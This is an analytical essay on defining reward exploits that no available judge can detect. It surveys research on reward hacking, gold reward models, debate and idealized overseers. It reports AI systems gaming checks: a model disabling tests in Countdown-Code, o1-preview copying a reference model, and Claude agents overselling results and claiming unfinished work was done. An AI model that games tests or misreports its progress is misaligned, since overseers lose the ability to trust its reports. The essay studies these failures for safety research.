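# Defining a reward exploit that no available evaluator can detect

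## What a reward exploit is and why defining one needs a second verdict

Reward hacking is a common failure in machine learning in which a trained system learns to score well on the measure its developers chose without doing what they wanted. A reward exploit is a single output that scores high but is bad. The standard example is a program that learned to play a boat-racing game and earned points for collecting power-ups, so it went in circles collecting them instead of following the course. Laidlaw (2025) opened the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* with this example and remarked that people know reward hacking when they see it.

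That is good enough for boats, because anyone watching the screen can tell that the boat is not racing. But developers now train AI systems to write code, summarise research and propose designs. For these tasks, a person's judgement of whether the work is good or bad may be no more reliable than the score, and then it is no longer obvious what "bad" refers to.

### Judges, reward models and red teams

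Much of a language model's training consists of scoring its answers and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer may be a person, a suite of tests that runs a program, or a second language model with a marking scheme. We call any scorer that is available now a judge, and write R for its score. We use the same term for training and evaluation because *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do much the same job, even though the two research communities rarely cite each other.

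Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers usually train a substitute. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people read a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. Developers then use these choices to fit a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, R. They usually assume that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ converts the difference into a probability, and they find the network settings that make the recorded choices most likely. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to raise its expected R, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. An AI rater can replace the people without changing the other steps.

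A developer can also raise a score without training the model, either by drawing, say, a hundred answers and keeping the one with the highest R (best-of-n selection), or by rewriting the model's instructions until the scores improve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) described a production system in which one such rewrite raised a judge's pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new instructions included the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

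Red-teaming is a deliberate search, by people or models, for outputs on which a system, or its judge, fails. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model whose outputs human readers recognise as gibberish. A top-ranked reward model scored all 800 of these outputs above GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. We can call this a failure without a theory because any reader would immediately give the opposite verdict.

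### The formal definition

In 2022 Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It compares R with a second quantity, which the literature calls the true reward or the gold reward. Call it V, the standard: whatever settles whether an output is in fact good. A policy is a system's whole rule for choosing what to do. Write R(π) for the total score that policy π earns on average, and V(π) for what it earns on average by the standard. Then R is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

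R(π′) > R(π) and V(π′) < V(π).

If no such pair exists, R is unhackable, and raising the expected score can never lower the expected true return.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who cares about all three equally, so each clean room adds 1 to V. Suppose R gives 1 for cleaning the attic and nothing for the other rooms. Cleaning only the attic gives R = 1 and V = 1, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen gives R = 0 and V = 2. R and V rank these two outcomes in opposite order, so this R is hackable. If R gives 1 for the attic and 1 for the bedroom, no such conflict arises, even though R still gives nothing for the kitchen.

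Now suppose R gives 1 for every room, and the owner values the attic at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 2. This R is safe. If the owner's value for the kitchen rises to 3, R becomes hackable, because it still ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone and the owner no longer does. R itself has not changed, so one cannot tell whether a score is exploitable by inspecting the score alone.

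The main theorem is that, once policies may randomise freely, R is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as V does, or if all policies tie under one of the two. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so a reward function amounts to a direction in the space of those frequencies. If R and V point in different directions, some small change in the frequencies raises R and lowers V. Such a change is always available because randomising policies fill a solid region of the space. With a finite list of policies, as for the robot, there are unhackable pairs outside these two cases.

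Calling a judge hackable tells us very little, since nearly every judge is. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable score need not lead to actual hacking. The definition also counts conflicts that nobody would worry about. A dishwashing robot could in principle earn a low dishwashing score and a high V by solving climate change, but training it to clean dishes won't teach it to do that.

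Later definitions are meant to be more useful. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from a base policy, which represents the behaviour the designers had in mind when they chose R. R must correlate with V over that behaviour, since otherwise optimising it never made sense. Hacking occurs when a system optimised for R achieves lower V than the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulation, R was average speed and V depended on total commuting time. The two correlate under ordinary human driving, but the optimised cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved fast while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

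In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object that theory in this area often measures a system against the best achievable result, even though a system can fall short of that and still do good. They count performance as detrimental only if it is worse than what would have happened with no AI agent deployed.

These improvements change where the line between acceptable and bad falls, but they still use V to draw it. Laidlaw and colleagues need V for both the correlation and the threshold. Marklund and colleagues assume that a designer could write V down, given enough time. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the true objective as unobserved. Wahi calls true reward an idealization and asks researchers to state what their independent evaluation measures rather than silently treat it as an oracle. So the definition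 identifies the conflicts if V is given, but it provides no way to obtain V.

### Where studies get V

In a few settings V is exact and easy to compute. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) builds one. The model has to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that hits a target, and it can edit both its answer file and the test file. R is 1 if the test passes. V is 1 if the expression really equals the target and uses each number once. An exploit is unambiguously R = 1 with V = 0. After training, one of the models cheated on 96% of problems, almost always by disabling the test. But as they note, true rewards are often hard or impossible to compute, and most researchers have had to find a substitute.

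The best-known substitute is a stronger reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studies how far answers can be optimised against a reward model before their quality drops. Human labels would have cost too much for the number of measurements needed, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised answers against a small model while tracking the gold score.

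The small model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n selection, the gold score followed d(α − βd), where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's ordinary ones, and α and β are constants the researchers fitted to the data. The gold score therefore peaks at d = α/(2β), and more selection past that point lowers it. Researchers still use this method. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label data for reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion.

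In these experiments the gold model is V because the experimenters stipulate it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out the gap between the labels and what people actually intend, which opens whenever labellers choose an option that only appears to match their intent. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the large reward model they used as V in their language-model experiment could also be hacked under enough optimisation pressure, so they decided not to train a system directly on it.

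In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) looked for answers on which reward models disagree. They trained an attacker to write answers that raise R₁ − λR₂, where R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ is the score from another reward model, and λ is a weight typically greater than 1. They also required R₁ to stay above what ordinary answers get. The attacker found high-scoring answers that just repeated the prompt, had gibberish in the middle or lacked punctuation. Disagreement was a good guide to quality only where it was large. Its correlation with quality, as judged by a gold model, was −0.70 among the attacker's answers and −0.05 among ordinary ones.

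To confirm that the answers were bad, Bukharin and colleagues used four human annotators and two language models. Against one target, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, the attack succeeded 83% of the time when the humans supplied V, 71% when DeepSeek-R1 did, and 24% when Llama 405B did. They suspect that adversarial answers can fool the language models as well, which is plausible, but the measured success of the same attack evidently depends on who supplies V. They also note that their method can miss a bad answer if all the reward models wrongly rate it highly.

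For code, held-out tests can supply the second verdict. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) took 154 hard programming problems, hid 30% of each problem's tests (ten at most), and left the rest in a folder where coding agents could read and edit every file. A program that passes the visible tests but fails a hidden one is flagged as a possible exploit. The method missed three cases in which Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a shortcut that did not solve the problem in general but passed every test, including the hidden ones. It also flagged a few legitimate programs that failed one hidden test because they were too slow or had missed an edge case.

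So the researchers added language-model judges, checks for tampering with the test files and, at the end, human review of 27 cases. The human reviewers made the final decision on whether a flagged program was a hack, but some of the problems had faulty tests, and the reviewers found it debatable what counted as cheating on those. They also assumed, apart from spot checks, that unflagged outputs were clean.

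A gold model, a second reward model, a hidden test and a careful human reader are all judges in the sense above, because they exist now and return a verdict. Comparing two judges is useful because it finds outputs that one scores too high according to the other. But if every available judge gives an output a high score, the comparison gives the same result whether the output is good or is an exploit that all of them missed. Adding another judge helps only if it scores the output low. Rejection by some available judge is therefore a decent way to find exploits, but it cannot be the definition of one.

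### Exploits and ordinary mistakes

A high R and a low V are not enough to show an exploit, because judges often overrate outputs when no exploit has taken place. Two programs might both pass the visible tests and still be wrong, one because it misses an edge case and the other because it simply lists the expected answers to those tests. Gabor and colleagues treat the first as a legitimate attempt and the second as a hack, which seems right. The difference is how each program got its high score.

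An exploit involves selection for high R. The forum post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* explains that one cannot diagnose reward hacking apart from a training process, because it is a property of the model, the reward and the true reward together. A flattering answer is an exploit if the model learned flattery from a judge that overrates it, but it is only a bad answer if the model never trained on that judge's scores and nobody used them for selection.

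The post distinguishes reward exploits from task gaming, which means cheating on a task that the prompt describes. In one of its examples, OpenAI's o1-preview was supposed to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, but instead copied a reference model and added random noise to its weights. Training that rewarded such tricks is one possible cause, but there are others, and the behaviour alone does not show which is responsible. Strictly speaking, then, a benchmark that observes agents only after training detects task gaming. The distinction is not sharp, because an agent that reruns the visible tests and revises its program until they pass is selecting for high R while it works on the task.

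Selecting outputs for high scores changes the effect of a judge's errors. Suppose the judge's score R is the sum of real quality V and random error Z, which both follow a bell curve around zero with the same variance. Across unselected outputs, the errors average out to zero. When outputs are selected for high R, the share of the score that reflects real quality is Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(Z)), a formula that Gao and colleagues derive. Here that share is one half, so an answer scoring four points above average is on average only two points better. This can happen even if no part of the system represents the judge's weakness.

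Random error of this sort only dilutes the gains, so it cannot explain why V falls while R rises. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall to selection leading to unfamiliar outputs, where the features the judge rewards no longer track quality. For example, a judge trained only on cases in which longer answers were better will keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

A single output is therefore hard to classify, because the same flaw may have been just as common before optimisation. Wahi suggests comparing the gap between R and V before and after optimisation. This separates error that optimisation amplified from error that was already there, but only for a system as a whole, not for a particular answer.

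### The pipe coating

We can use an invented case to compare the candidates for V: the verdict of an idealized overseer, the consequences that appear later, and what the model itself knows. A city's water company asks a model for a coating to line its drinking-water pipes. The model's developers trained it on reviewers' scores, so its training selected for high R. The model proposes a coating, and every human and AI reviewer gives the proposal 9 out of 10. The four versions below have the same proposal and scores and differ only in the facts behind them.

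- (a) The coating leaches a toxin into the water after eight years. The model's internal state registers this, and the proposal does not mention it.
- (b) The coating leaches the same toxin after the same eight years, but nobody had any evidence of it, and neither did any model, including the one that made the proposal.
- (c) The coating has no hidden fault. It wears out sooner than the usual product but spares the city a long season of dug-up streets, and well-informed reviewers who weighed this properly would split on whether it is a good bargain.
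- (d) The coating was a sound choice on everything that anyone could have known. In its third year a freak flood strips it from the pipes and fouls the water.

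## How an output can be bad when every available judge approves it

An output can be bad even when no available judge can find a fault in it. In versions (a) and (b) of the coating case, every reviewer approves a coating that will leach a toxin. A sceptic could object that we know about the toxin only because the example stipulates it, and that calling an output bad may mean nothing if no available judge can detect the fault. Two puzzles from computer science avoid this problem. In both, mathematics determines whether an output is good or bad, but even a judge much cleverer than the system that produced it cannot tell which.

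### Facts that a cleverer judge cannot see

*Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016) uses the example of a strong agent that sets a weaker agent's rewards to explain why intelligence alone does not make a good overseer. In our terms, the strong agent is the judge, the reward it sets is R, and the weaker agent is a producer that tries to raise R. The judge should set R so that the producer does as well as it can by V. This can fail even though the judge is smarter, because the producer may have thoughts while producing its output that the judge never has.

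The first puzzle uses a one-way function O, which is easy to compute but infeasible to run backwards. SHA-256, which turns any file into a string of 256 bits, is a standard example. An output y is good if some input beginning with 111 produces it, meaning y = O(111x) for some string x. The producer can easily make a good output by picking an x, putting 111 in front and applying O. The judge sees only y and has to work out whether such an x exists.

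In the puzzle, x must have a fixed length, say exactly 128 bits. If x could have any length, practically every 256-bit string would be the output of some input beginning with 111, and so would be good. With 128-bit inputs, at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings are good, so a random string is good with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸, which is effectively zero.

The other detail is the computational assumption. One-wayness, which means that nobody can feasibly recover an input from its output, is too weak here because the judge only has to tell whether the input began with 111. For example, a function that copies the first three bits of its input into its output and scrambles the rest beyond recovery is one-way, but the judge can read the 111 straight off the output. The puzzle requires the stronger assumption that no test the judge could feasibly run distinguishes O(111x), for a random x, from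 a random string of the same length. Cryptographers call a function with this property a pseudorandom generator.

Under that assumption no feasible judge can reward the right behaviour. Let R lie between 0 and 1, and let ε be the largest average difference that any feasible test can find between the two kinds of string. Then

|average R on strings O(111x) − average R on random strings| ≤ ε,

because the judge is itself a feasible test. If it scored the good strings noticeably higher, running it would tell them apart, which the assumption rules out. So a producer that does the work and a producer that sends random bits earn practically the same reward. More intelligence helps the judge only if it brings something like 2¹²⁸ trials or a mathematical shortcut. Such shortcuts would exist if P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Without one,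 the judge stays ignorant of a fact that an unlimited computer could settle by trying every x.

The second puzzle is a Sudoku with many solutions. The producer solves it and hands in part of its solution, and V is high if that part extends to some complete, legal grid. A partial grid can break no rules and still have no legal completion. For example, a small grid that uses the digits 1 to 4 might have 1, 2 and 3 in the first three cells of the top row and a 4 further down the last column. No digit repeats, but no legal digit is left for the last cell of the top row. This is easy to see on a small grid, but on a huge one the conflict may emerge only after a very long search. Unless P = NP, no method can decide quickly in every case whether a partial grid has a completion. The judge can solve the puzzle itself, but it will probably find a different solution from the producer's, which is no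 evidence against the producer.

Both puzzles can be solved by making the producer hand over x, or the completed grid, since the judge can check either one easily. But this works only when an output is good because something exists that the producer can show. In a variant from jessicat, a string is good if it is *not* O(111x) for any short x. An honest producer picks a random string and has nothing to show that would prove there is no such x. A dishonest one picks a random x and sends O(111x), which looks just as random. The judge could insist on a provably random procedure, though jessicat doubts that this would generalise to very different problems. The variant fails jessicat's condition for good oversight, which is that R be an "efficient estimate" of V from the producer's point of view. Practical worries often resemble this variant, because a claim such as "the coating leaches nothing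 harmful" is also a claim of absence.

The puzzles are an answer to the sceptic, but they are not examples of reward exploits. R is nearly constant in them, so training on it doesn't push the producer towards bad strings, except that random bits may be easier to make than good strings. An exploit needs a judge, such as a person, whose mistakes favour some bad outputs over good ones in a way that selection can find.

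### Research that reviewers judge badly

The practical argument is clearest for research on AI safety. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) examine a leading proposal to let AI agents do a growing share of that research. They call a task crisp if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree about it, as with a mathematical proof. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria but may still be easy to judge. For example, few people could define what makes something a picture of a bus, but almost everyone can recognise one. The trouble comes from *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which they define as "tasks without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed".

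The word "systematically" matters because hiring more reviewers and averaging their ratings can cancel out random errors, but not a bias that all the reviewers share. A model trained on those ratings can learn to exploit that bias.

Bowkis and colleagues' main example is an overall assessment of how likely it is that the next AI system is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). Someone has to judge how far an honesty test predicts behaviour outside the test, and then combine many such results. They imagine ten papers that all support the conclusion that a system is safe. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each paper has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the probability that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, about one in ten million. If the papers rest on one shared assumption and fail together, the probability is 20%. The combined assessment can therefore be far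 too confident even when the uncertainty reported in each paper is correct.

Human researchers make such errors as well, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research should be harder to spot:

- Training on human approval weeds out the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss.
- AI agents make mistakes that people would not, so reviewers don't think to look for them. An agent might name the file for a scheming test scheming_test.py and so tip off the model under test.
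- Copies of a model share weights, training data and training methods, so their errors coincide more than those of separate human researchers.
- Agents can produce far more research than people, which leaves more room for hidden connections within the evidence.
- Some solutions may rest on arguments that no human can follow.

Only the pressure of training on approval produces reward exploits in the strict sense. The other four factors make any mistake harder to catch, whatever its cause. The overlap between copies may be the most troublesome of the five for a red team, because a second copy of the model is the easiest second opinion to get.

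Reviewers in other fields also make mistakes, which sometimes last for decades. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, and abandoned it only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Physicists recover from such errors because later work exposes them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, lacks *safe* feedback loops. An overoptimistic assessment could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned system, and people might discover the mistake only through the harm it did.

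This claim is about when the error is discovered and how much harm it does, so it still holds if the error eventually comes out. It applies fully only to systems that could do catastrophic damage. Developers do learn from weaker systems, and Bowkis and colleagues grant that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models often state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. They worry that methods that work on those models may stop working on models more capable than people, and success on the weaker models cannot rule that out.

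### Approval first, discovery later

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which Ryan Greenblatt wrote in April 2026, describes this problem in daily work. Greenblatt had mostly been using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often as autonomous agents on long, difficult tasks that a program could not easily grade. On these tasks, the models oversold their results, played down problems and said they had finished when they clearly had not. A project would seem to be making decent progress, and Greenblatt would later realise that it had gone much less well.

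Using a separate copy of the model as a reviewer helped somewhat. But the reviewer sometimes believed write-ups that claimed successes that had never happened, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told it to look for the exact type of cheating involved. Reviewers' ratings sometimes tracked real progress surprisingly poorly, in part because runs that cheated looked better despite achieving less. In one project, several agents worked in parallel on improving a number, and Greenblatt asked another model to merge their approaches and describe the differences. One approach had a better number because of blatant cheating. The merging model did not clearly flag this, although it confirmed the cheating immediately when Greenblatt asked.

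Greenblatt also noticed that reviewers seemed somewhat worse at judging a project if the agents had already used periodic reviews to steer it. If that impression is right, optimising against one reviewer can also make a different reviewer less effective, even without further training.

Greenblatt stresses that this is one person's experience of unusual workloads, and in many of the examples it is hard to tell whether the model was misleading or just not good enough. Newer models have since replaced these two. Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that these particular problems would shrink greatly within a year, but thought similar ones would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and no program can verify the result.

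*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides earlier controlled evidence that approval can rise without quality. It tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback improves answers or only makes people approve more of them. The models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even for the time. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. V was based on the answers of three to five people who had no time limit. In a programming task, the model wrote a Python program, and V was 1 if the program passed all the problem's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

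The training score R imitated human judgement. For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models in turn, one fitted to people's ratings of similar arguments and one to general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, R was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had usually relied on two or three simple tests of their own. 35 readers and 10 student programmers judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. Readers had three minutes per answer, and programmers had ten minutes per program.

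| Task and training score | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

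Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless. Wrong programs from the trained model could pass every test an evaluator wrote, whereas the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on V itself, its wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the flaws in R caused the earlier misleading outputs, which makes them reward exploits by the formal definition.

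The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment had limited time, and both untimed readers and the full set of tests could detect what they overlooked. The outputs were therefore not exploits that every available judge would miss. The experiment did not compare evaluators of differing ability, so it does not show how much of the effect better judges would have removed.

### What caught cases can support

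The same limit applies to every documented case. Wen and colleagues could count false approvals because they had V. A closer look showed Greenblatt that models had oversold their work. A case enters the literature only after somebody detects it, so the literature cannot contain an exploit that no available judge detects. Experimenters can approximate such an exploit by withholding an answer from two panels of judges and counting the failures that both panels miss, but the experimenters still know the answer.

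The caught cases suggest, by extrapolation, that even the best judge we have today overrates some outputs. People given ten minutes to check a program approve some that a full set of tests rejects. AI reviewers accept write-ups that a suspicious person recognises as misleading. When researchers have optimised outputs against one judge and then brought in a better one, they have often found outputs that the first judge overrated. We don't yet have a better judge to check today's best one against, but it would be odd if it were an exception.

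This extrapolation is a good reason to believe that some undetected exploits exist. It is a poor guide to how many, because nobody knows what fraction has been caught, and it gives almost no reason to suspect any particular output that has passed review. It also fails where a judge leaves little room for improvement. For example, a program that checks a formal proof line by line is nearly conclusive on whether the proof is valid, so a better judge could mainly check whether the theorem is the one people wanted.

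### Judges that reject good answers

Judges can also reject correct answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists, nearly all with a definite answer that is hard to guess. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access, solved 49 of them. The researchers had at first marked several of these 49 answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had contributed those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. Once the experts corrected these errors, Astra's answer was right in every case.

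Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found the same thing on a larger scale when physicists audited six physics benchmarks. On the three that draw on published exercises and exams, the auditors examined 152 apparent model errors and attributed only four to the model. The rest came from faulty questions, wrong reference solutions or bad grading. One grading program marked P/(3√6) wrong because the reference solution wrote the same quantity as √6P/18. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test built from experts' questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit, though some of the rise may be due to the audit cutting the number of questions from 202 to 116.

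A red team that used these reference solutions as V would have recorded correct answers as failures. As models become more capable than the people who write the answer keys, a mismatch with the key becomes weaker evidence that the model is wrong.

But these corrections do little to show that judges' approvals are sound, because they started from answers that a grader had marked wrong. On four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues audited only questions on which the grader had failed all of GPT-5.6-Sol's attempts. If a model and a reference solution share a mistake, the grader marks the answer right and this kind of audit doesn't examine it. When a numerical answer is hard to guess, a wrong answer is unlikely to match the reference unless both contain the same mistake. A reviewer's approval of a research proposal gives no similar protection, because a wrong proposal can win approval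 in many ways.

Some researchers also doubt that "unverifiable" describes a fixed class of tasks. When early language models were asked to reproduce a published experiment, their code met almost none of the requirements on a grading checklist, and the task seemed impossible to grade. Later models met some of the requirements, and graders could then use the same checklist to tell better attempts from worse ones. On this view, tasks look unverifiable partly because current models are weak, and that part of the problem will go away as models improve.

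That seems right for tasks where somebody already knows what a correct result must contain. But the water company has no checklist for a new coating whose dangers nobody has thought of yet. Some work also gets harder to mark as it improves, because once most of it is right, the remaining mistakes are usually subtle.

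## Failure as what an idealized overseer would reject

Under the first definition of failure, an output is bad if an idealized overseer would reject it. An idealized overseer is a judge who has enough time, the relevant facts and help from AI systems, and whose verdict nobody is manipulating. Judges who get an output wrong often correct themselves in better conditions, as the TheoPhysEval physicists did when they rechecked their own solutions. The definition extends this pattern to better conditions than any available judge has.

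The idealization I is the full list of improvements to the judge, and V_I(y) is the score the judge would give output y after all of them. A reward exploit is then an output with a high R and a low V_I, from a system selected for high R. V_I is undefined until I is specified. "Enough time" could mean an afternoon or a thousand years. "The relevant facts" could mean everything anyone knew when the water company chose its coating, or they could also include the freak flood of version (d). The overseer approves the coating unless the facts include the flood.

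An idealized overseer is not available now, so its verdict can differ from that of every judge we have. This standard also gives an answer in jessicat's first puzzle, which no feasible judge can solve. An overseer with unlimited time could try all 2¹²⁸ inputs, so there is a fact about what it would conclude even though nobody will ever run the search.

### Approval after reflection

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed using such a verdict to direct an AI system. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* describes an agent that picks the action its human operator would rate highest "upon reflection". It contrasts this agent with a goal-directed one, whose designers first write down a utility function over outcomes and then build a system to maximise it.

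The best argument for the overseer definition is that people can often describe a trustworthy reviewer when they cannot describe a good output. The water company has no checklist for a good coating, but it could ask for chemists and doctors to study the proposal and the test data for as long as they need, without a salesman present. The same kind of description would work for a bridge or a research paper. This matters because we need a definition of failure precisely for the tasks that nobody can specify in advance.

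The overseer's score has to reflect how much is at stake, so ranking the options isn't enough. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the new coating is harmless and slightly better than the usual product, and it expects the overseer to know the truth. If the overseer gives 1 to the best option and 0 to everything else, the new coating has an expected score of 0.99 and the usual product 0.01, so the agent accepts a 1% chance of poisoning a city for a slight improvement. If the overseer gives the new coating 1 when it is harmless and 0 when it is toxic, and always gives the usual product 0.999, the agent chooses the usual product because the new coating's expected score is only 0.99.

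"Upon reflection" still needs a definition, and *Humans consulting HCH* offers a recursive one. A person answers a question with access to a machine that answers any question exactly as she would if she had access to such a machine. In effect, she can consult a copy of herself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. HCH is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH".

HCH is easier to understand with a finite number of levels. Let HCH₀(Q) be the person's unaided answer to question Q, and let HCHₙ₊₁(Q) be her answer when she can consult HCHₙ. If every copy asks ten questions and there are six levels below the top, the lowest level has 10⁶ copies. If each works for an hour, together they do about 500 years of full-time work, yet the person at the top reads only ten answers. When asked about the coating, she might ask what its ingredients turn into after years in chlorinated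 water. The copy that receives this question would then ask the level below a separate question about each ingredient.

The post calls HCH the "best precisely specified model" its author has of a person's enlightened judgement, but also pretty problematic. One problem is that some understanding takes one mind months to build and may not break up into questions that a fresh copy can answer in an hour. Another is that HCH supplies a huge amount of time but does not by itself supply facts. All the copies are the same person, so if she has a false belief about chlorine, every copy has it too.

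### What Google DeepMind's overseer would know

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan, as of April 2025, for preventing severe harm from AI systems that match or exceed the best human experts. One part of the plan is amplified oversight, which uses AI systems to help people judge AI outputs. For a given input and output, it aims for feedback as good as that of an idealized overseer, a person who "understood all of the reasons that the AI system produced that output" and "had unlimited ability to reflect on the correct decision".

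The first condition is about only the system's reasons, not all the relevant facts. Shah and colleagues count as a reason any factor the system could in principle predict, even one that it can't put into words and that researchers would have to detect in its internal activations. They also count habits that training built in without the system having any explicit belief about them. But they exclude facts wholly outside the system. If a model jokes about death to a user who is at a funeral, and nobody told the model about the funeral, the funeral is not among its reasons.

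In version (a) of the pipe coating example, the model's internal state represents the toxin, so an overseer who understood everything behind the proposal would know about it and reject the coating. In version (b), no model had any evidence of the toxin, so an overseer could understand all of the model's reasons, reflect indefinitely and still approve. An overseer who knew all the facts about the coating would reject it in both versions. These are two different definitions of failure, and a phrase like "what an ideal overseer would say" could mean either.

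Shah and colleagues accept the gap, saying that oversight of this kind would not catch harm that the system did not know about. In their example, which is close to ours, an AI system designs a new compound that turns out to have destructive properties nobody expected. They call this a mistake rather than misalignment, and rely on ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged release, to deal with it. This division makes sense for a developer, who cannot train a system to disclose what it does not know. But a red team that defined failure by the DeepMind target would have to record the coating in version (b) as a success.

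Their main method for approaching the target is debate, in which two copies of a model compete to point out flaws in each other's outputs to a human judge. For example, a lawyer would need a very long time to check a contract of several thousand pages, but can quickly check a few lines that the second copy has picked out. The second copy might be wrong about the flaw, so the first can reply, and the exchange continues until it reaches a point the judge can settle.

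The theoretical case for debate is strong. If both debaters play optimally, a judge who can only do quick calculations can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The judge follows only one line of argument through an enormous tree of possible ones, but optimal debaters take the whole tree into account when they choose that line.

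Debate even handles jessicat's variant in which a string is good if it is *not* O(111x) for any short x, and an honest producer has nothing to show. A rival debater can expose a bad string by producing the x, which the judge can confirm by applying O once, and no such x exists for a good string. But a rival who has only the string would need something like 2¹²⁸ trials to find x. The original theory assumes that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. Later work relaxes this assumption, but Shah and colleagues still treat it as an open question whether lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

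### A chain of chosen successors

Some outputs have effects so distant or strange that a present-day person could not evaluate them even with a full description. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, sketch a way for such a person to set a standard anyway, by choosing who should judge in her place. The procedure is in an appendix on what they call indirect normativity, and for a simple world without chance it goes as follows:

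1. An AI system considers many possible actions, each of which leads to a different future. Each future contains people whom Alice, the user, could trust with the decision. Usually these are versions of Alice herself one day later.
2. Alice asks the system what happens to these people over the next 24 hours. If one version of her gets fed and another misses a meal, she will probably prefer the first. She does not try to work out any long-run consequences. Call her favourite H₁.
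3. H₁ chooses a favourite successor, H₂, from the same set of futures. H₁ does not exist yet, so the system has to predict the choice.
4. H₂ chooses H₃, and so on for a long time. The system then picks its action by predicting how much the last person in the chain, H_limit, would like it.

V is therefore the predicted verdict of H_limit. Nobody in the chain has to make a judgement beyond their ability. Alice only has to recognise a good day, and each successor may know slightly more than the one before, until one understands enough to judge the far future. A person can also hand over to someone else, such as when she is about to die or thinks another person is wiser.

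Small errors at each step could add up and lead the chain to a bad outcome. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already live with this risk, since everyone makes daily choices that affect who they will be tomorrow and hopes the process ends well. I is then much like the gradual growth people rely on now, which makes it less arbitrary than a thousand years alone in a room.

The reply depends on some substantial assumptions. Keeping people safe and fairly happy must be relatively easy, even while the AI system carries out complicated plans. People must be content for AI systems to do the basics and wait while later generations decide what they want. The people in the chain must be broadly reasonable. And the system must answer questions about its predicted futures honestly, which is the problem the rest of the 2021 report addresses. Christiano and colleagues use the procedure to argue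 that honest answers to simple questions might be enough to direct a very capable system. They don't claim that the procedure is precise or even necessarily desirable.

The chain also has trouble with version (b) of the coating. Real people who lived through the eight years would discover the toxin and condemn the coating, but the procedure uses the system's predictions of those people. A system with no evidence of the toxin would predict healthy successors who are pleased with their pipes, so the coating would pass. If the system is honest, the chain catches version (a), as the DeepMind overseer does.

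### Evidence of failure, or what makes it a failure

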